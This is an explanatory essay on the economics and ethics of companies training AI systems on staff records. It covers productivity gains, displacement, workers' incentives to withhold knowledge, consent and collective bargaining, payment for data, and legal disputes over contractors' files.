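Customers can benefit a great deal from systems that learn from staff. The assistant in the call-centre study helped workers solve 15% more problems an hour, with no measurable loss of quality on average. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from companies' AI investment to "organization capital", durable knowledge of how to produce things efficiently in a particular firm. The paper measures this capital from job descriptions rather than staff records, but if staff records contain much of the same knowledge, a company that didn't use them would give up part of the gain.

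The losses fall on far fewer people than the gains. Suppose a company with a million customers replaces 30 support workers who each earn $40,000 a year. It saves $1.2 million a year, or $1.20 per customer if it passes on the whole saving. Each worker loses $40,000 a year until she finds other work. The total gain may well be larger than the total loss, in which case the company could compensate the workers and still gain. It usually has no obligation to do so, and customers get the saving only if competition forces prices down. In Cullen and colleagues' model, if workers don't realise that their records train AI, total output stays the same or rises, but their later pay falls and the company keeps the gains.

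Any labour-saving machine can put people out of work, so those who object to using staff data have to explain why staff who taught the system deserve more than anyone else who loses a job to a machine. The obvious reason is that they supplied part of what replaced them. However, the people who supply the records are often not the ones who lose out. A company may train its system on its top performers' chats and then stop hiring juniors, and schedulers at other airlines may eventually lose their jobs because Google bought Spirit's messages.

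Savings today may also mean fewer experts later. In the theoretical model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a novice becomes as skilled as an expert by working alongside one, and AI can prevent this by letting experts manage without novices. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a paper on software developers, offers a partial answer: the specifications and context that teach an AI agent can also teach the next developer. The call-centre study fits this, since novices seem to have kept some of what the assistant taught them, though they could learn from it only because the company had hired them.

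### Copying a worker without keeping her

Firms learned from their workers long before AI. In the early twentieth century, engineers practicing scientific management timed workers with stopwatches and turned the best methods into instructions for everyone. Workers also learn from their employers. When a worker leaves for a competitor, the law mostly allows her to use skills that her former employer paid to develop.

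Scale is part of what has changed. An experienced support worker who mentors two colleagues a year reaches 20 people in ten years, and the company has to employ her throughout. A model trained on her chats can help thousands of people at once and continue after she leaves. It can also do more than older methods of keeping knowledge, such as manuals, which need somebody to follow them.

Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe how a single decision can outlast the worker who made it. A support worker rejects an AI system's reply and grants the customer an approved hardship exception instead. From there:

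1. The company saves both replies in a log.
2. A quality team turns her reply into a model answer that the system can look up.
3. Engineers use the two replies as a pair, one worse and one better, to adjust the model.
4. A later assistant inherits the adjustment.

The company can find and delete a worker's reply while it is in the log, but once the reply has been used to train the model, its effect is not a separate item that the company can remove. If the worker resigns, she keeps her judgement but loses access to the prompts and examples she built up in the assistant, and the company goes on using what it learned from them.

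Ekelhart and colleagues do not conclude that the worker owns the result. She developed her judgement with help from colleagues and clients and with her employer's resources, and the log of her work also contains confidential customer information. Precedent therefore gives a company a good case for learning from its staff, but a weaker one for using what it learns to replace them.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

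An employer can also argue that if it didn't build the system, a competitor would build the same one and take its customers. The staff would then lose their jobs anyway, perhaps along with everyone else at the company.

That depends on whether the competitor can get suitable records. Data brokers tell companies that public data is exhausted and offer them $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Brokers have an interest in saying so, but the offers suggest that company records are hard to replace. Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that even very capable AI would need examples from a particular workplace to do well there. Robots and general-purpose models have since learned some tasks from other people's data with only a few demonstrations, so an employer's records may not stay hard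 to replace.

If a company's records are scarce, its decision whether to use them matters, because rivals can't easily build the same system without them. If the records are easy to replace, rivals can go ahead, but then the company gains little by recording its own staff. The employer's argument that rivals will build the system anyway is strongest when each firm holds its own records of similar work. For example, all large insurers have claims handlers, so one insurer's restraint would not protect its handlers for long.

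Even then, competition is a reason to build the system, but it doesn't justify doing so secretly or without paying anyone. At the 1.7 cents a message that Google paid for Spirit's archive, paying staff would hardly affect a company's ability to compete, though they might reasonably ask for more. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, argue that the rush to adopt AI is a series of deliberate economic decisions, not simply the march of progress. Competition limits those decisions, but a company under pressure to cut costs can still choose whether to use a model as an assistant or a substitute, and whether to retrain the people it no longer needs.

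### Why staff may hide what they know

Suppose a factory pays a seamstress for each shirt. When she speeds up from 10 shirts an hour to 15, the factory cuts the rate per shirt. Next time, she and her colleagues will stay at 10. Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hold back because good work today leads their employer to demand more tomorrow. Soviet factories also held back when planners raised the targets of those that had beaten them.

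AI training gives workers a stronger reason to hold back. A factory that cuts the rate still needs the seamstress to sew, but an employer with a good enough record of her skill might not. A simplified version of the model by Cullen and colleagues shows when hiding pays. A worker gains by holding back what she knows if

c < b × (A₁ − A₀)

Here A₁ is the hourly value the company could later get from her position without her if she shares her knowledge, and A₀ is that value if she hides it. Her share of the gain in pay bargaining is b, and c is the hourly burden on her of hiding it now, such as the effort of avoiding recorded channels and the risk of getting caught.

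In the earlier example, b is one half and A₁ is $60. If the system would be useless without her chats, A₀ is zero and hiding her skills protects $30 an hour of her later pay. If her colleagues' chats would produce a system worth $58 anyway, hiding them protects only $1. Workers therefore have little reason to hide common skills but a strong reason to hide rare ones, and the people with rare skills are the ones the employer most wants to copy.

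When workers hide how they do their jobs, everyone can end up worse off, including the company. Suppose hiding lowers a worker's output from $100 to $80 an hour this year, and a system trained on the incomplete records adds $10 an hour next year. If the worker's hours are the same in both years, the gain makes up for only half the loss, and the company and its staff have less to share than if nobody had built the system. In such cases, Cullen and colleagues conclude, the company would do better to commit to not training AI on its workers' data. It would also have to convince workers that it will keep that commitment, which is difficult if they can't check what happens to the recordings.

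### What workers have done so far

Workers have a lot of information they could withhold from their employers. In the first survey by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had not recorded, and 59% had work-related information in private messages or email. There is less evidence that workers would sabotage the records. People who had learned that work data can train AI were more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were only 3% less willing to let the researchers train AI on their survey answers. The gap was much larger in the later experiment, which offered a $10 bonus for the answers.

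In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people object to sharing itself. They asked 61 full-time professionals in personnel, sales, marketing and management to work through a realistic problem, such as a customer's demand for a discount, and then decide whether an organisation could reuse what they had written. 30 of 31 agreed when the users would be other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when the users would be AI systems. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to show how large it is.

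Workers often can't share what they know with colleagues without also sharing it with their employer's AI model. An engineer who explains a repair in the company chat teaches her colleague, and her explanation also becomes training data if the company trains on the chat. If she marks the ticket "fixed" and explains the cause by phone, her explanation stays out of the training data, but a colleague who joins next year won't be able to read it either.

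Staff could also spoil the data, for instance by rating the worse of two drafts as better. None of the cases in the table is known to have involved this. The tailors near Delhi took off their cameras, but the devices also gave them headaches, so their motive is unclear. Many data workers keep training systems they expect to replace them, presumably because they need the money. Staff have a clear incentive to hide what they know, and people say they would act on it, but nobody has measured how often they do so in their own jobs.

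The prospect of replacement can also affect colleagues whose jobs are safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models people who work one after another on a joint task. If one of them slacks off, the colleagues after her may do the same and the task may fail. An AI system in a later position keeps working whatever she does, so her slacking matters less. The company may then have to pay her more to keep up her effort, which offsets part of the wage it saved by using AI.

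A large field experiment is testing whether rewards can overcome workers' reluctance to build AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, describe a consulting firm that planned to invite about 5,000 employees to build such agents. Half the teams can earn recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The trial runs until July 2027 and has no published results. Because the participants are volunteers, its results will apply less to support workers whose employer records every chat.

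### Privacy, income and control over a skill

Workers who object that a company is "taking their data" may be worried about different losses. They may lose privacy, because someone learns what they wanted to keep to themselves. They may lose income, through lower pay or the loss of their job. They may also lose control over their skill, because others decide how to use their way of working, even after they have left.

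| Case | Privacy | Income | Control over skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre study | Minor, since managers already reviewed chats | Possible loss of bargaining power | Strong for top performers |
| Commonwealth Bank | Minor | Strong, after 45 announced job cuts | Strong for staff who wrote scripts |
| Klarna | Unknown | Strong for outsourced agents | Unknown |
| Meta | Strong | Feared, not established | Strong |
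| Spirit Airlines | Strong | No share of the price; job risk mostly at other companies | Stronger for schedulers than cabin crew |
| Garment companies near Delhi | Strong | Little pay for the footage; job risk distant | Present, since workers can't recall the footage |
| Film actors | Minor for public performances | Strong | Strong |

The Spirit settlement dealt mainly with privacy, and its reported terms still let Google train agents on the staff's skills. Ekelhart and colleagues similarly argue that the problem at Meta "does not end if monitoring stops", because the company can keep what it has learned.

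Paying workers for their data doesn't give them back control over how it is used, and asking for their consent may not either. Under the 2023 film contract, an actor can win damages for a scene made with her digital replica without her agreement, but she can't get the scene removed. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) treats the power to shape the outcome as a step beyond informed consent. For example, a support worker might gladly agree to train an AI assistant but have no say when her employer later lets it answer customers alone.

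Giving a worker control over her own records would not protect her income. An airline scheduler could forbid her employer to train AI on her messages and still lose her job to an agent trained on messages from another airline. The Hamilton Project, the economic policy programme that published Acemoglu and colleagues' proposals, lists "expertise theft" among the practices to discourage. The phrase fits the loss of control better than the loss of income, because a scheduler whose skill has been copied still has that skill, though fewer employers may need to pay her for it.

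Protections for workers can conflict with each other. Removing names from the records protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence of who should get credit or payment. In the study by Song and colleagues, some participants wanted acknowledgement and others wanted anonymity. To let workers withdraw or take away their contributions, a company would have to record who supplied each one and for what purpose, which means keeping a more detailed record of every worker.

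## Individual consent, collective bargaining or payment

Four kinds of rule could give workers a say in how their employer uses their data, or a share of what it earns from that data. Individual consent requires the employer to get each worker's permission. Under collective bargaining, it needs their union's agreement. Statutory limits ban or restrict some uses even if workers or their union have agreed to them. Payment rules let the employer use the data if it pays for it. Real arrangements often combine these rules. The film actors' union, for instance, bargained for both consent and payment.

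### Why all 100 workers sign

A firm has 100 workers and wants to train an AI system on records of their work. It needs data from any 60 of them and offers $200 to each worker who signs a consent form. If it builds the system, every worker loses $10,000 in future pay, including those who refused to sign. What one worker gets depends on how many of the other 99 sign:

| Others who sign | She signs | She refuses |
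|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | +$200 | $0 |
| Exactly 59 | −$9,800 | $0 |
| 60 or more | −$9,800 | −$10,000 |

Signing leaves a worker $200 better off unless exactly 59 others sign. Anyone who expects at least 60 others to sign therefore gains by signing too. If all 100 workers reason this way, they receive $20,000 in total and lose $1 million, even if the firm doesn't deceive or threaten anyone.

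If p is the probability that exactly 59 others sign, signing pays when

$200 > p × $10,000

so she should sign if p is below 2%. If she thinks each colleague has a 60% chance of signing, p is about 8% and she should refuse. At 70%, p is already below 1% and she should sign. A firm that can convince its staff that most of them will sign can therefore offer very little.

The workers could stop the system if 41 of them refused and kept their word. But the firm could offer $11,000 to one of the 41. She would come out $1,000 ahead, and the other 99 would bear the rest of the loss.

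People don't always decide by this arithmetic. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, 41% of those who had learned about AI training turned down $10 for the use of their survey answers. At that rate of refusal, the firm would get 59 signatures, one fewer than it needs, and would probably raise its offer.

### How other people's sales lower the price

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar problem on online platforms, where people lose privacy rather than wages. In its model, a platform buys users' data to predict what each user is like. Users resemble one another, so each sale also reveals something about people who did not sell. The more others have revealed about a user, the less additional privacy she loses by selling, so she will accept a lower price.

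Suppose there are two users, and each would lose $1,000 if the platform knew everything about her. Each user's data is an imperfect measure of her that gives away half of this on its own, so a single seller would want $500. If the platform buys from both, it can pay each of them only

p = v × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ (2 × (4 − ρ²))

Here v is the $1,000, and ρ is the correlation between the two users, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0, the price is $500. At 0.9 it is $222, so the platform gets both users' data for $444, less than it would pay for one user's alone. Each user loses privacy worth $627 in return for $222. The low price therefore does not mean that people care little about their privacy.

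Some of these trades are still worthwhile, because the platform may value the information more than the users value their privacy. But Acemoglu and colleagues argue that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and may make users worse off.

The firm in the example can pay $200 for a similar reason: once enough colleagues have signed, a worker does little to protect herself by refusing. To protect privacy, the paper proposes a mediator that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about others, but this would not help her. The firm wants to buy the skill that colleagues have in common, and if the mediator removed that from their work records, they would have little left to sell.

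Consent works better when the harm falls mainly on the person consenting. A worker who keeps her private messages out of the training data protects most of their content, whatever her colleagues do. Even then, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that a worker can't foresee what she is agreeing to. For example, a model trained on a voice actor's audiobook recordings could later produce political endorsements in her voice. They add that she can't meaningfully withdraw consent once the company has trained the model.

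### A union that negotiates for everyone

Now suppose the firm needs an agreement with a union that represents all 100 workers. Together they stand to lose $1 million, so the union will accept nothing less. If the system is worth $1.5 million to the firm, any payment between those two amounts leaves both sides better off. Splitting the $500,000 gain equally between the two sides would give each worker $12,500, which is $2,500 more than she loses, and leave the firm with $250,000.

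If the system is worth only $600,000 to the firm, the union blocks it. That is a good result if nobody else is affected, because the workers would lose $400,000 more than the firm would gain. But if customers would get faster answers worth $700,000 to them, the system would do $300,000 more good than harm. The union would still block it, because the firm receives none of the $700,000 and so can't offer it to the workers.

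| | Worth $1.5 million to the firm | Worth $600,000 to the firm | Worth $600,000 to the firm and $700,000 to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain or loss, including the workers' $1 million | +$500,000 | −$400,000 | +$300,000 |
| Individual consent at $200 | Firm builds it | Firm builds it | Firm builds it |
| Collective bargaining | Firm builds it and pays at least $1 million | Union blocks it | Union blocks it |
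| Legal ban | Law blocks it | Law blocks it | Law blocks it |

A union can also agree to a bad deal if its members don't all face the same risk. Suppose an AI system would cost 40 workers $25,000 each and the other 60 nothing. If the firm offered everyone $5,000, the deal could pass by 60 votes to 40, and each of the 40 would end up $20,000 worse off. The firm would pay $500,000 in total, half of the $1 million its workers would lose.

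The union's bargaining power also depends on whether the firm can get similar records elsewhere. If a bankrupt competitor sells the firm an archive from 60 people who did the same job, the union loses this leverage. Bargaining across an industry would reduce this problem. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose organisations that pool the information of many producers, mainly journalists, researchers and creative professionals, and negotiate with AI companies over permitted uses, reporting and pay. Independent producers who negotiate prices together risk breaking antitrust law, so the paper recommends that governments protect them with "safe harbor" rules.

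### Objections to a veto

Negotiations take time, and AI systems can go out of date quickly. Suppose the firm would earn the $1.5 million evenly over three years, until a better system replaced this one. Six months of talks would cost it $250,000. If the workers' losses stayed the same, that would be half of the gain the two sides had to share.

A veto also creates a risk of hold-up, where one side demands more once the other has spent money it can't get back. Suppose the firm has to spend $400,000 on development. If the two sides settle terms first, they have $100,000 to share, and an equal split leaves the firm with $50,000. If the firm spends the money first, the union can ignore that cost and ask for the same $1.25 million as before. The firm would accept and lose $150,000, since walking away would lose it the full $400,000. A firm that foresees this won't start. Negotiating before development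 avoids the problem, but it is difficult when nobody knows what the system will be worth.

Hold-up would be far worse if the firm needed every worker's signature, because each of the 100 could demand most of the gain for herself.

Only current employees vote on a collective agreement, though it also affects customers and future hires. If the union rejects an AI assistant, a novice who would have learned faster with it has no way to object. Current employees can also be too willing to accept payment. A worker who retires next year might gladly take $12,500 for a system that mostly lowers her successors' pay.

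These are good arguments against a veto without a time limit, but few workers have one because French, German and American law all provide a way to break a deadlock. Deadlines and outside arbitration limit delay and hold-up, but they do much less for customers and future staff.

### Bans and minimum prices

A law can protect the 100 workers without requiring them to trust one another, and it can cover other employers too. But a ban also stops the system worth $1.5 million, even if the firm would gladly compensate everyone.

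In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, some people value their privacy more than the platform values their data. Closing the data market does more good than harm if these people lose more while it is open than everyone else's data is worth, after subtracting the privacy the others give up. In a numerical example with two groups of ten people, fairly weak correlations between the groups are enough to meet this condition. Nobody has measured the equivalent gains and losses for work records, so legislators who ban the use of these records are relying on judgement.

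A law could instead set a minimum price, but the price would have to account for the losses of workers whose data the firm doesn't use. At $10,000 a worker, the firm would buy 60 workers' data for $600,000, and the other 40 would each lose $10,000 and get nothing. The firm would go ahead with a system worth $700,000 that costs the staff $1 million. For the firm's payments to equal the total loss, the price would have to be about $16,700 for each of the 60. *Too Much Data* finds that taxes on data sales could achieve the best outcome if each person had her own rate, which is impractical. A single rate might help under some conditions.

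### Data as labour

The best-known argument for payment is in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). The paper argues that companies treat data as a free resource and neglect the part users play in creating it, and that it would be better to treat data at least partly as labour and pay for it. The argument is about users of online services, not employees.

*Should we treat data as labor?*, whose authors include Lanier and Weyl, proposes paying people for their data. It argues that people who get nothing for their data have no reason to improve it, so payment could lead to better AI as well as a fairer distribution of income. The price of data stays low because a few large companies do most of the buying, which economists call monopsony. More competition might help, but the paper argues that it probably would not be enough. It suggests data labour unions,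 which could call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data, and raises the possibility of a minimum data wage.

The argument about incentives still applies to employees, even though they already get a wage. An engineer who earns the same whether they write "fixed" on a ticket or explain the repair has little reason to explain it.

### What one worker's data is worth

To pay workers according to their contribution, a company has to measure it. The obvious method is to compare the value of the system with and without one worker's data:

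mᵢ = V(all workers) − V(all workers except i)

Here V is the value of a system trained on the data of the workers in brackets, and mᵢ is the marginal value of worker i's data. If all 100 workers in the example sign, the firm could lose any one of them and still have enough data, so each marginal value is zero. If exactly 60 sign, the system can't work without data from every one of them, so each marginal value is $1.5 million. The marginal values then add up to $90 million, which is more than the system's total value of $1.5 million.

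The Shapley value avoids both results. Each participant's share is the average value she adds when she joins, taken over all the orders in which the participants could join. If only the workers count as participants, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being the 60th to join, which is when the system becomes possible. Her share is therefore 1% of $1.5 million, or $15,000.

That gives the whole value to the workers, although the system also depends on the firm. With the firm as a 101st participant, the same method gives it about $609,000 and each worker about $8,900, which is less than the $10,000 she loses. A payment that fairly reflects a worker's contribution can therefore fail to cover the harm to her.

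Most real systems improve gradually instead of starting to work at the 60th worker, but one person's marginal value is usually still small, because colleagues' records overlap. Suppose the value of a system grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, as the accuracy of robots roughly did with hours of video:

V(N) = b × ln N

If a system's value is b × ln(N), where N is the number of workers whose data trains it and b is a constant that sets the scale, each worker adds about b ÷ N. With 1,000 workers, these marginal contributions add up to only about 14% of the system's value. A worker can add more if they have knowledge that nobody else's records contain, such as the only clerk who understands an old billing program.

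Measuring each worker's contribution to a real model takes a lot of computation. Testing it directly for 1,000 workers would require training the model 1,000 more times, each time without one person's data, and the Shapley value requires testing many more combinations of workers. Vincent and colleagues call for more research on estimating the value of data, so that both sides know what they are bargaining over. Paying by measured contribution could also encourage staff to pad their messages. Equal shares, or shares based on hours recorded, would be less accurate but much easier to calculate.

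### Hiring experts to demonstrate their work

AI developers pay far more when they ask professionals to demonstrate a task. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project called Mercury, at $150 an hour. They wrote prompts and built financial models in Excel, one a week, for deals such as stock market listings. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then a test on financial statements and another on modelling. The models had to follow the industry's conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer sent back any that needed correction before OpenAI used them.

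Pay varies enormously with the field and the company:

- Mercor, the data supplier that bid for Spirit's archive, advertised $90 to $150 an hour for financial advisers to test and refine AI systems, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026).
- Less specialised work pays less. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions and answers.
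- Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).
- For experts in law, medicine and finance who live in the United States, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the advertised rate on 4 December 2026 at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

At the price Google paid for Spirit's archive, $150 would buy about 9,000 staff messages. Experts are paid more partly because a developer can ask an expert for exactly the example it needs and have her correct it. She can also refuse, unlike an employee whose messages are auctioned, so the developer has to offer enough to attract her.

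Even these rates pay for the expert's time, not for the money the model later saves. If 100 bankers worked ten hours a week for 50 weeks, they would cost $7.5 million, however many banks used the model. El Chmouri reports that the project aimed to replace entry-level tasks at investment banks. The former bankers agreed to take part and were paid, but today's junior bankers did not agree to it and were not paid. A union at one of the banks could not have stopped the project, because the demonstrations came from people outside the banks.

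### Files from past jobs

A professional can sell a new demonstration of her skill, but the files from her last job usually belong to the company she worked for. Visual effects artists said Mercor asked for such files anyway, including scenes with camera and motion-tracking data, according to Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*. Mercor replied that it "does not buy intellectual property", although some of its messages included the phrase "looking to purchase".

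The dispute reached the courts in April 2026. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, counts at least seven class actions filed against Mercor after a data breach. Plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor trained its clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor said it "strongly" disputed the "speculative claims".

Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like* quotes a plaintiff who said Mercor's reviewers encouraged contractors to use real data from their firms if they redacted it or changed it slightly. He said that when he wrote to protect confidential information, reviewers criticised the work as too short and vague. Another plaintiff, who used to work at Goldman Sachs, said he had seen financial models that he suspected came from other companies. He also alleged that the monitoring software on his computer had recorded his use of his bank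 account and about 240 applications. No court is known to have ruled on these claims.

If the reviewers did say this, they faced the same conflict between confidentiality and useful data that Meta did. A former banker can avoid this conflict by building a new financial model of an invented company, but that takes longer than uploading an old model.

Because Spirit owned its employees' messages, it could sell them without the employees' consent, while an employee who sold the same messages to Mercor would probably have broken her contract.

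### Sharing the gains and leaving data use free

A government could also let firms train on staff records and concentrate on who gets the money. Suppose the $10,000 loss in the example is an average, because 20 of the 100 workers lose their jobs and each loses $50,000 before she finds another. The firm could compensate them in several ways, again with invented amounts:

| Method | Cost to the firm if the system is worth $1.5 million | Who gets the benefit | Who may miss out |
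|---|---|---|---|
| Severance of $50,000 | $1 million | The 20 who lose their jobs | Outside contractors, people the firm no longer hires, staff whose pay falls |
| Retraining at $10,000 a person | $200,000 | Those of the 20 who find work that uses the new skill | Those who don't |
| 20% of the gain to staff | $300,000 | All 100, at $3,000 each | Anyone who leaves, unless the scheme includes her |
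| 20% tax on the gain | $300,000 | Whoever the government chooses | Depends on how it spends the money |

Of these, only severance would stop the firm from building the $600,000 system, because it makes the firm pay for the whole loss. The system would still be profitable under the others. But a firm can avoid severance by not replacing people who resign or, as Klarna did, by buying fewer hours from a contractor.

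Retraining is cheap by comparison, but it helps only if another employer wants the new skill. That is uncertain when AI is improving in many occupations at once. A support worker who retrains as a bookkeeper may face the same problem again in three years.

Profit shares give workers a reason to help build a good system, since they earn more if it succeeds. In the example, staff would need two-thirds of the gain to recover $1 million. They would also have to trust the firm's estimate of what the system earned. A share of company-wide profit is easier to check, but pays nothing while the company is losing money. El Chmouri reports that OpenAI had not yet made a profit as of October 2025.

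Tax revenue can help workers whom a deal at a single company wouldn't cover, such as those at other firms who lose their jobs to the system. The government also doesn't have to work out whose data trained which model. Vincent and colleagues mention a "data-dependence tax" on AI companies as one possibility. But they doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate across borders.

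The government could also pay the workers their $1 million out of general taxes. The firm could then build the system that the union blocked, from which customers would have gained $700,000, and the workers would lose nothing. But the firm would also have no reason not to build a system worth $600,000 to it and nothing to anyone else. Charging the firm for part of the compensation would discourage some of these wasteful systems, though it would also stop some useful ones.
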